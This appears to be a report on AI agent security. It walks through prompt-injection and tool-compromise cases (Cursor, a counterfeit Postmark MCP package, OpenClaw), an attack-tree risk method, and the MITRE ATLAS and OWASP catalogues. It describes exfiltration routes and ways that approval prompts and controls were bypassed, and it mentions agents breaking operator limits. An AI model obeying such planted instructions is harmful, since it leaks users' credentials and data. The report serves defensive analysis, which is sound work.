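In the Cursor case, Backslash Security hid an instruction in the title of a web page. When a user asked Cursor to read the page with an add-on tool, the instruction made the coding agent run a command that found two files of credentials and sent them to the researchers' server. A better-trained model might have ignored the title. A rule against running commands after reading an outside page would have prevented the theft whatever the model did, and so would a sandbox that blocked access to either the files or the unknown server. With monitoring alone, the company could only have learned of the theft and replaced the stolen credentials.

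Cursor's request for approval may have offered little protection, because the researchers had encoded the command and the user would have seen mostly unreadable text. O'Reilly's poisoned skill for ClawdBot also triggered a request for approval, which users granted because the address in the command resembled that of the official registry.

When the security company Zenity reported a similar theft through the project-tracking service Jira, Cursor replied that users should review each tool and use only those that read trusted content. The developer Simon Willison interprets this as advice to remove untrusted content, one of the three ingredients of the "lethal trifecta". That is sound advice for a tool that reads a company's own manuals, but it rules out tools meant to read the web.

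The Postmark case was a real attack. Postmark, a service that sends email for businesses, had not registered the name "postmark-mcp" in npm, a public directory of software packages. Someone else did, and published working copies of Postmark's tool there. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, 15 versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. MITRE reports that the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week by then.

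The model's behaviour made no difference here, because the agent asked the tool to send a message to the right person and the tool added the extra recipient in ordinary code outside the model. Approval wouldn't have helped either, because a dialogue box built from the tool call would have shown only the recipient that the agent chose. A sandbox with a strict list of permitted network destinations would have let the copies through, since they travelled with legitimate mail. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* quotes Koi's co-founder as saying that such tools are missing from companies' inventories and skip the usual vendor reviews.

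Among the environment measures, those that govern what a company installs could have stopped it. Checking who published the package would have shown that it wasn't Postmark. A company that kept to a reviewed version and read the changes before updating could have noticed the one new line. Waiting to update might also have been enough. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and was published on 1 October, so a company that installed updates two weeks late could have seen the warning in time.

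Permissions could have limited the loss by keeping password resets and invoices away from this tool. The company could have caught the theft from records only by comparing the recipients in the agent's log with those in the mail service's log. Both logs would have shown the same number of messages sent, but only the mail service's would have contained the extra address.

In the OpenClaw case, the malicious link ran a script in the user's browser. The script made the assistant's control interface reveal the token that proves a user's identity, then used the token to change the assistant's settings and run a command on the computer itself. DepthFirst, the company that demonstrated the attack, needed no prompt injection because the script didn't have to influence the model.

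One token could disable both OpenClaw's approval step and its sandbox. In the formula, each one's chance of failing was 1 once the attacker had the token. If changing safety settings had required a separate login, the approval step would have stayed on and shown the user an unexpected command. A container that nobody could switch off remotely would have confined the command but left the attacker in control of the assistant and its accounts. The script took milliseconds, so an alarm could only have shortened what followed.

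Two of the three cases are researchers' demonstrations, and together the three provide little evidence of how often each kind of attack happens. They do show that a company could spend its whole budget on prompt-injection filters and still be exposed to two of the three attacks.

### MATRA: estimating the risk in advance

A company needs to know which controls matter in its own system before anything goes wrong. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for working this out and applies it to a realistic but invented OpenClaw installation. In the example, a developer runs an online booking service and uses the OpenClaw assistant to look after it, giving it orders through Telegram messages. The assistant also answers customers' support emails, runs commands and has full access to the live customer database.

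The analysis starts from what the business could lose. The researchers listed seven assets, such as the database and the stored keys, and derived nine harmful outcomes, eight of them with a high impact. They then drew an attack tree for each outcome, breaking it down into what an attacker would have to achieve and the ways to achieve it. Part of the tree for a dishonest customer who wants other customers' records looks like this:

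- **Outcome:** other customers' records reach the attacker. This requires both of the following.
  - **The attacker redirects the assistant**, for example with instructions hidden in an attachment to a support email.
  - **The records leave the system**, by any of several routes:
    - the assistant runs a command that uploads them;
    - the assistant emails them;
    - the assistant's Telegram reply contains an image address with the records inside it, which Telegram opens automatically.

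Analysts rate the likelihood of each route as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the controls in place. An attacker will prefer the easiest route, so each of the two requirements gets the rating of its most likely route. The outcome needs both requirements to be met, so it gets the lower of the two ratings. Analysts then score likelihood and impact from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiply them to get a risk score of up to 9.

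| Outcome | Control | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer steals other customers' records | Sandbox with no network access | 9 | 9 |
| A customer steals other customers' records | The same sandbox, a list of permitted email recipients, and removal of data-carrying addresses from replies | 9 | 3 |
| A competitor overloads the database | Limits on the cost and number of queries | 9 | 3 |
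| The assistant corrupts bookings by mistake | Read-only access to the database | 6 | 3 |

The sandbox made no difference to the first score because it contained only the assistant's commands and file tools. The messaging tool ran outside it, so the assistant could still email the records or send them in a Telegram reply. The sandbox didn't help with the database either, because the assistant needs the database to do its work.

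The last row involves no attacker. The developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the assistant writes a database command that leaves out the "unpaid" condition. Customers who have paid receive cancellations, and the payment system starts refunding them. With read-only access, an ordinary case of least privilege, the assistant could not have changed any bookings.

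The scores rank risks but don't measure how large they are. Van hamme and colleagues ran no attacks, and the ratings are expert judgements on a three-point scale. When the impact is high, the score can only be 3, 6 or 9, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that thefts would fall by two-thirds. They chose coarse scales deliberately and recorded each rating so that others could dispute it. They suggest using test results or operating records to improve the estimates.

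The rules for combining ratings can overestimate or underestimate risk. When an attack needs two things to happen, taking the lower of their ratings is cautious, because both can't happen more often than the rarer one does. Rating only the easiest route can underestimate an attacker's chances. If five independent routes each work 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 67%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate such cases, and recommend looking at the full set of routes as well as the easiest one.

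The relatively good score for the list of permitted recipients is also somewhat doubtful. The list is supposed to keep the records from the dishonest customer, but the assistant's job is to answer customers. If the list includes everyone with an account, the attacker is on it and can receive the records in an ordinary reply. The company would need a further rule that a reply may contain only the recipient's own data.

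### Where to spend first

Halving any one factor in the formula halves the chance of harm, so cutting the share of hostile emails the model obeys from 5% to 2.5% helps as much as cutting the share of thefts the monitoring misses from 50% to 25%. Which layer to improve depends on what each improvement costs, how far the company can trust it, and whether it shares a weakness with the other layers.

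On those grounds, the first defence to add is protection for the controls themselves. The office assistant's approval settings, list of recipients and logs should belong to accounts that the assistant can't use. This blocks almost no useful work, because the assistant never needs to change them, and it removes a cause that could defeat several layers together. MITRE records tampering with an agent's configuration in the one-click attack, in HiddenLayer's takeover of OpenClaw through a web page, and in a demonstration with poisoned rules files for coding assistants. MITRE's researchers looked for such recurring steps when they mapped the OpenClaw incidents. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them chokepoints, meaning techniques that attackers rely on.

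Enforced limits on the few actions that do serious and lasting harm come next. For the office assistant, the main such action is sending files outside the company. Van hamme and colleagues argue more generally that such limits are the most effective controls, because defences against prompt injection can reduce successful attacks but can't eliminate them. Their case study can't settle this, because only limits could have lowered its scores. The analysts rated prompt injection as highly likely throughout and didn't test a filter or a better model.

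Better models have some advantages over limits. A model that recognises the stranger's instruction as hostile protects every route, whereas a limit covers only the routes that somebody thought of. A better model is also more likely to ask which Mike Anna means. And it doesn't interfere with honest work, whereas the policy that stopped every attack on AgentDojo also halved the share of tasks that an ordinary agent completed.

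Van hamme and colleagues don't estimate how much useful work would be blocked, and it could be a lot. With read-only access, the assistant can't cancel even the bookings it should cancel. They also suggest a milder control in which the database holds each change until a person confirms it. The developer would then see that the assistant was about to cancel several thousand bookings instead of a few dozen.

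A rough calculation shows when a limit is worth its cost. Suppose a rule on outgoing attachments delays 20 legitimate messages a month, costing $100 in total staff time, and a leak would cost the company $50,000. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the monthly chance of a leak by more than 0.2 percentage points. If ten hostile emails arrive each month and each has a 0.15% chance of causing harm, the monthly chance is about 1.5%, so a rule that prevents most leaks is clearly worthwhile.

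If a new model obeys hostile emails a tenth as often, the monthly chance falls to 0.15% and the rule costs more than it saves. But the company should keep the rule if a leak would cost $5 million, or if the layers fail together as in the second row of the opening table, because the chance with the new model is then still about 1.9%. Better models therefore weaken the case for broad restrictions on everyday work before they weaken the case for limits on disastrous actions. A company that doesn't know whether its layers share weaknesses has a reason to remove its limits slowly.

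Logs are cheap enough to start at once, but paying staff to watch them makes sense only after the company has cut false alarms to a number the staff can check. Cheap filters for incoming text can also be added early, as long as nobody uses them as a reason to widen the assistant's access.

### Coverage and effectiveness

Companies often record their defences on a threat matrix by colouring each covered technique green. A green cell usually means that someone has linked a control or an alert to the technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains why this is weak evidence that the control works.

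In Feffer's example, an attacker makes Windows run a program at a set time, using a command, a script, a task file or a direct change to the system's settings database. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where Feffer works, calls each of these methods an implementation. The matrix shows a technique as green even if a company's alerts detect only two of its eight known implementations.

Existing alerts can be weak in two ways. An alert for a particular file name lacks robustness, because the attacker can rename the file. An alert lacks precision if it responds to something that legitimate programs also do all day, because most of its warnings will be false. Robustness and precision often conflict, since the behaviour that an attacker can't avoid may also be common in ordinary work. Feffer notes that two organisations can show the same green cell but have very different capabilities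 behind it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 detection rules for Windows and likewise concluded that links to ATT&CK techniques don't show the depth or quality of detection.

A preventive control can also stop one implementation of a threat and leave others open. In the booking service, "data theft by the agent" would have turned green when the developer installed the sandbox, although the assistant could still email the records. OpenAI had a control against a similar kind of theft in ChatGPT, which stopped the model from building web addresses that contained a user's data. The control worked as intended, but in 2025 the security company Radware got around it by supplying ready-made addresses, which the model could open one after another to spell out what it had found.

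Some of the links in ATLAS fill a cell but have little to support them. At least five mitigations link to prompt injection: access control, guardrails, prompt instructions, alignment and logging. The access-control link recommends restricting who can use the model so that attackers can't inject prompts. That can stop a stranger from typing into the chat, but it doesn't stop the stranger's email, which reaches the office assistant through Anna's authorised session. MITRE links prompt instructions to five techniques with the same one-sentence explanation, that the instructions can tell the model to refuse unsafe inputs. One link, from an entry on how companies distribute their models, describes only what an attacker could do, not how the measure would help.

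A more useful record would list the ways to carry out each technique in the company's own system and which control stopped each one in a test. For theft by the office assistant, the list might include an email, a calendar invitation to an outside guest, a shared folder, a link and an automatically loaded image. Testers should try every route with all the layers running, because only that directly measures the chance of harm. They should also repeat the attacks with the filter off. Otherwise, the filter will stop most attempts and the testers will learn almost nothing about the layers behind it.

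In such tests, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of harm is no higher than 0.0015 would take about 2,000 representative attacks with no successes. Few companies will test every cell this thoroughly, but they can do so for the handful of outcomes that would hurt them most. Even a few dozen attempts would distinguish a failure rate near zero from the 60% or 90% rates that appear when layers share a weakness.

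## How catalogues are kept current

MITRE and OWASP both revise their catalogues as new attacks appear, but they use different criteria for what to include. MITRE adds a technique once someone has shown that it works, however rare it is. OWASP ranks ten broad risks by a vote of practitioners and, since 2026, also by a count of incidents.

### From a report to an ATLAS entry

MITRE adds new attacks to ATLAS from its own investigations and from outside proposals. Cunningham and Dotter describe a process for submitting techniques, mitigations and case studies, which MITRE developed in a project that began in 2024 and involved 16 companies.

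The technique behind the theft of Anna's invoices, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, entered ATLAS in September 2025 with data version 5.0.0. MITRE worked on that release's agent techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The release also introduced the maturity labels for techniques:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
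- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A technique would be labelled Feasible if a university lab had used it to get a test assistant to forward invoices, and Demonstrated if a red team had done the same to a realistic company assistant. The counterfeit Postmark tool, which copied its users' email to an attacker, is the kind of evidence that justifies the label Realized. One real incident is enough for that label, so a defender can't tell from it whether attackers use a technique daily or have used it once.

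The evidence isn't always easy to classify. MITRE files each case study as an exercise or an incident. In one case, a man extracted the GPT-3 access key from MathGPT, a public website that solved maths problems, and told the site's makers. In another, security researchers reached the private code of the face-recognition company Clearview AI through a misconfigured login. MITRE calls the MathGPT case an exercise and the Clearview case an incident, although nobody in either case was trying to steal anything. Deciding whether a technique counts as Demonstrated or Realized can require a similar judgement.

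The mitigation aimed most directly at the invoice theft is to restrict an agent's tools once the agent has read untrusted data. MITRE created this entry a little later, on 29 October 2025, along with five others on agents.

| Entries created | New mitigations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2025 | M0000 to M0025 | 26 |
| 29 October 2025 | Three on permissions, one each on human approval, untrusted data and memory | 32 |
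| 25 November 2025 | Segmentation, validation of inputs and outputs, deepfake detection | 35 |
| July 2026 | AI red team (21 July), limits on resource consumption (31 July) | 37 |

Eight of the eleven additions deal with agents. The total does not include revisions to existing mitigations. On 31 July 2026, MITRE revised 17 mitigations and added two, raising the count from 35 to 37. A company that read only the two new entries would have missed most of the changes. The July release appears to be the latest, although a monthly schedule would have produced four more by the end of November.

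### Monthly releases and the OpenClaw report

MITRE updated ATLAS irregularly in 2024, with three updates that year and gaps of several months between some of them. By May 2026 it was releasing updates monthly. MITRE's *Version History* shows that ATT&CK still gets new content about twice a year, in April and October. If attacks come to light evenly through the year, the average wait for the next release is half the interval between releases, or about two weeks for ATLAS and three months for ATT&CK, plus time for analysis.

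Some incidents need a response within a month. MITRE published its first rapid-response report, on the personal assistant OpenClaw, on 9 February 2026, weeks after O'Reilly found the exposed control interfaces in January. The investigation identified the techniques that attackers relied on, which Sundar calls chokepoints. *MITRE Corporation*, a web profile of the organisation, credits the investigation with seven new techniques.

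Defenders can act on such a report before anyone has written a new mitigation. If several attacks depend on changing the assistant's configuration, a company can lock the configuration that day. But a few incidents on one product may reflect that product's design more than weaknesses common to agents, so a technique that looked essential in February may matter less in other products.

### How OWASP ranks risks

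OWASP's list for language model applications has only ten entries, and practitioners' judgement used to determine their order. For the 2026 edition, OWASP gave practitioners' votes three-quarters of the weight and incident data the remaining quarter. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes the project's founder, Steve Wilson, as saying that this was the first time there had been enough data to matter. OWASP drew on public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. About 14% of the 7,714 incidents lacked enough detail for OWASP's classifiers to sort them.

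In simplified form, a risk's combined score is 0.75V + 0.25D, where V is its score in the vote and D is its score in the incident data, both on the same scale. A risk that trails another in the vote can overtake it only if its lead in the incident data is more than three times the gap in the vote. OWASP's project leaders wanted the data to move an entry when the two scores are far apart, without letting one year of noisy data overturn the judgement of hundreds of people.

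The weighting helps explain how prompt injection stayed first, with many votes but relatively few recorded incidents. Misinformation had few votes and many incidents, and rose from ninth place to seventh in SC Media's ordering.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Jeremy London of Keeper Security attributes the rise to changes in the products. When OWASP first drew up the list, most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools, but agents with memory and access to files are now normal. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize disputes the ranking. He argues that a system needs enough freedom to act if it is to find and close its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave it less secure. That may be true of an agent that maintains software, but the office assistant doesn't repair anything, and permission to email strangers wouldn't help it close security gaps.

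### What incident records miss

Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products. If a company gives its own assistant access to every folder and the assistant leaks the contents of one, there may be no faulty product to report. These databases therefore probably undercount bad configuration, which matters more for agents than for chatbots.

Lists of public incidents also leave out failed attacks. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. A detection is only an attempt, and some will be false alarms, but a short list of public incidents probably doesn't mean attackers have lost interest.

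A rough calculation with invented rates shows how both can be true. Suppose a company's assistants handle 10,000 prompts a day and 1% contain an attack, which makes 100 attacks a day. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, about 100 will succeed in almost three years. If the company notices a tenth of those, and a tenth of the ones it notices become public, there will be one public record in that time.

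Harm without an attacker is missing for another reason, since ATLAS has no column for it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, calls some of these cases "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits without being directed to by the operator or an adversary. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies must now use for AI.) The document's ten practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. If developers follow these two, catalogue makers will have more to work from than the incidents that outsiders happen to discover. But the practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, so an incident such as a message sent to the wrong person will probably stay private.

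### How users keep up

Few security teams can reread a whole catalogue every month, so MITRE also publishes ATLAS in formats that software can load. ThreatQ, a platform for collecting information about attackers, can import the techniques automatically. With each major release of ATT&CK, MITRE publishes one list of changes for people and another for software. ATT&CK Sync helps organisations bring new versions of ATT&CK into their own records, and MITRE has copied this tool into its collection of ATLAS software.

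Identifiers matter more than names because names change. A copy of ATLAS kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists AML.T0001 as "Search for Publicly Available Adversarial Vulnerability Analysis", while MITRE's July file lists it as "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis". A company that had filed its notes under the old name could still find the entry by its number. The same goes for LLM Plugin Compromise, which MITRE renamed AI Agent Tool Invocation in version 5.0.0. Names also vary in OWASP's separate list for agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a single set of slides, calls risk ASI01 both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack".

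OWASP's numbers for language model risks are less stable, because they give a risk's rank and the ranks change. LLM10 was Unbounded Consumption in the 2025 list but is Improper Output Handling in the 2026 list, according to Invicti. MITRE created its entry on resource limits on 31 July 2026, citing "LLM10:2025", and OWASP published its new list on 3 August. The citation is still correct because it includes the year, but anyone who looks up LLM10 without the year will now find the wrong risk.

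A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one catalogue to entries in another, so that a company doesn't have to analyse the same attack several times. If the developer of the office assistant has already tested for data theft using ATLAS, an auditor who works from the OWASP list can use a crosswalk to see which risks those tests relate to. OWASP maps its 2026 list to ATLAS, to NIST's guidance, to CWE (a list of common software weaknesses) and to its own list for agents. In September it added a wider crosswalk to security, risk and compliance frameworks.

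The links in a crosswalk between catalogues are approximate. One broad risk, such as excessive agency, corresponds to many techniques, so a test of one technique doesn't cover the whole risk. A crosswalk also goes out of date whenever either catalogue changes. With twelve releases of ATLAS, two of ATT&CK and one OWASP list a year, a crosswalk of all three could need checking 15 times annually.

Even MITRE's own catalogues need better links to each other. Only four of the 37 ATLAS mitigations refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK, and none of the four is about agents. The overlap is growing. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). A security team may now have two MITRE numbers for the same attack, such as the stranger's email.

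### Turning red-team findings into tests

A company can learn about other organisations' incidents from a catalogue, but it has to test its own assistant to find out whether an earlier repair still works. The ATLAS entry on red teaming (M0035) recommends turning confirmed failures into regression tests, which a team repeats after each change to check that old faults haven't returned. The team can also use the red-teaming results to write detection rules or set conditions for releasing a new version.

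Suppose a red team gets the office assistant to forward invoices by hiding an instruction in an email. The company blocks outgoing attachments to unknown addresses and saves the email as a test. Whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the mail tool, a program delivers that email to a copy of the assistant and checks whether anything is sent outside the company.

A conventional program normally passes or fails such a test the same way each time, but a model's behaviour varies. If the assistant still obeys the email 5% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The company needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The rule on attachments runs in ordinary code, so testing it takes far fewer runs.

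Like any fixed test, saved attacks can lead developers to defend only against those exact words. MITRE therefore recommends using automation to replay and vary attacks, and human testers to adapt to the defences they meet. It also wants teams to remove anything they leave behind, including instructions planted in an agent's memory. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE is preparing attack scripts for others to use, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. Testers can choose which model to attack, so two companies could run the same attack on different products and compare the results.

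### Errors and outdated copies

Some mistakes in the July file would mislead software more than people. The guardrails entry recommends telemetry logging but links to M0021, which is about prompt instructions, instead of M0024. A person who follows the link will see the mistake at once, but a program that builds a list of required measures from the links would leave out logging without reporting an error.

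Some of the dates are unreliable too. The date field in the alignment entry gives 31 July 2025 as the last modification, but the entry cites papers from May and June 2026, so someone probably typed the wrong year. The file's own modification date is 27 May 2026, two months before its newest entries. A program that relied on that date to decide whether to download the file again would miss everything MITRE added in July.

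Secondary sources add their own errors. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a web page from April, gives 84 techniques and 32 mitigations for version 5.4.0 of February 2026. But the creation dates in MITRE's file show that 35 mitigations had been created by the end of November 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* already gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 of November 2025. The April page probably repeats an old count beside a new version number. *MITRE Corporation* also lists techniques added in January and February but keeps the total at 84, and it gives 42 case studies but mentions one numbered CS0050.

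These changes don't make the security advice wrong, but they make statements such as "we cover 90% of ATLAS" hard to interpret unless the company names the version. A company that had adopted 32 of the 35 mitigations available in December 2025 could claim 91% coverage, but the same defences would have given it 86% by the following August.

### Fast updates and stable standards

Defenders learn about new attacks sooner when releases are frequent, but every release can also change things that others rely on, such as the identifiers companies write into contracts, test plans and alert rules. If each monthly ATLAS release takes two working days to review, a company spends 24 working days a year on reviews, compared with four for a catalogue that changes twice a year. A small company may reasonably skip most ATLAS releases.

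An organisation can reduce the work of keeping up with a catalogue by tying its contracts and audits to one dated version and moving to a newer one once or twice a year. Its security staff can still read rapid-response reports and new entries as they appear and act on the urgent ones. The contract stays clear, and staff can lock an assistant's configuration without waiting for a renegotiation.

Retired entries also need care, because they can return. ATT&CK marks an entry as revoked if another entry replaces it and as deprecated if none does. In October 2026, MITRE restored a deprecated technique for delivering malicious phone apps that it had last included nine major versions earlier. A company that had deleted its tests for that technique would have had to write them again.

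### Who maintains the lists

Companies that sell security products do much of the work on these catalogues. Zenity helped write ATLAS's techniques for agents, and its co-founder Michael Bargury sits on the review board of OWASP's agent project. Six of the eleven board members Sotiropoulos lists work for companies that sell AI or security products, including Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. The contributors to MITRE's Secure AI project include the security companies CrowdStrike and Fortinet as well as five banks. Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, is an executive at the security company Exabeam.

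These companies see attacks on many customers, and their researchers found several of the cases in ATLAS, including the Postmark theft. A catalogue written only by people without products to sell would have fewer examples and get them later.

Vendors profit when a list makes a risk look urgent or recommends what they sell. OWASP announced its 2026 list together with four new sponsors and an expanded directory of security products. The same announcement quotes Bargury, who says that businesses can use the ranking of excessive agency to decide where to start, and that they need to limit what a fooled agent can reach. Vendors' commercial interest means that their endorsements add little evidence, but it doesn't show that Bargury is wrong, since independent researchers give similar advice.

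Some ATLAS mitigations name particular products. The entry on memory hardening lists Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and three other tools, and the guardrails entry cites product pages from Microsoft, NVIDIA and Datadog. These examples help developers who have never seen such a tool, but a reader can't tell whether a named product performed well in a test or was just familiar to the person who wrote the entry. Publishing test results beside each product would help buyers more than excluding vendors from work on the catalogue.

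In February 2026, MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council to support the integrity and long-term future of ATT&CK, the older catalogue. OWASP's review board includes at least one government scientist, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who co-wrote NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks with Hamin and others. Shared contributors help the catalogues agree on terms, but they also make agreement between two lists weaker confirmation than it would be if the lists had been written independently.

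### NIST's work on agents

A government standard could give companies a steadier reference, but NIST's work on agents consists mostly of drafts and plans.

| Work | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST began it in early 2026 with a public request for information on securing agents |
| Security controls for agents | Proposed, for single agents and for groups of agents |
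| Agent identity | Two blog posts, in August and October 2026 |
| Taxonomy of attacks and mitigations | First public draft, with comments due by 18 December 2026 |
| Practices for agent incidents | Published in October 2026; voluntary |

The law firm Pillsbury describes the standards initiative as an effort to make agents secure and able to work together. The security controls would be the most practical result for the office assistant's developer. NIST already has a large catalogue of controls for ordinary computer systems, SP 800-53, and plans "overlays" that select and adapt those controls for particular uses of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five proposed uses, two of which involve agents. NIST published the concept in August 2025, but only the overlay for predictive AI has draft content so far, an annotated outline issued in January (NIST, 2026).

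In *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argues that agents should be built on a strong identity foundation. In *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, Booth (2026) follows with principles for designing such systems. Neither post is a standard that a company could be audited against.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so NIST renamed the overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS but did not change the documents it had already issued. A developer who searches for only one of the two terms will miss part of the guidance.
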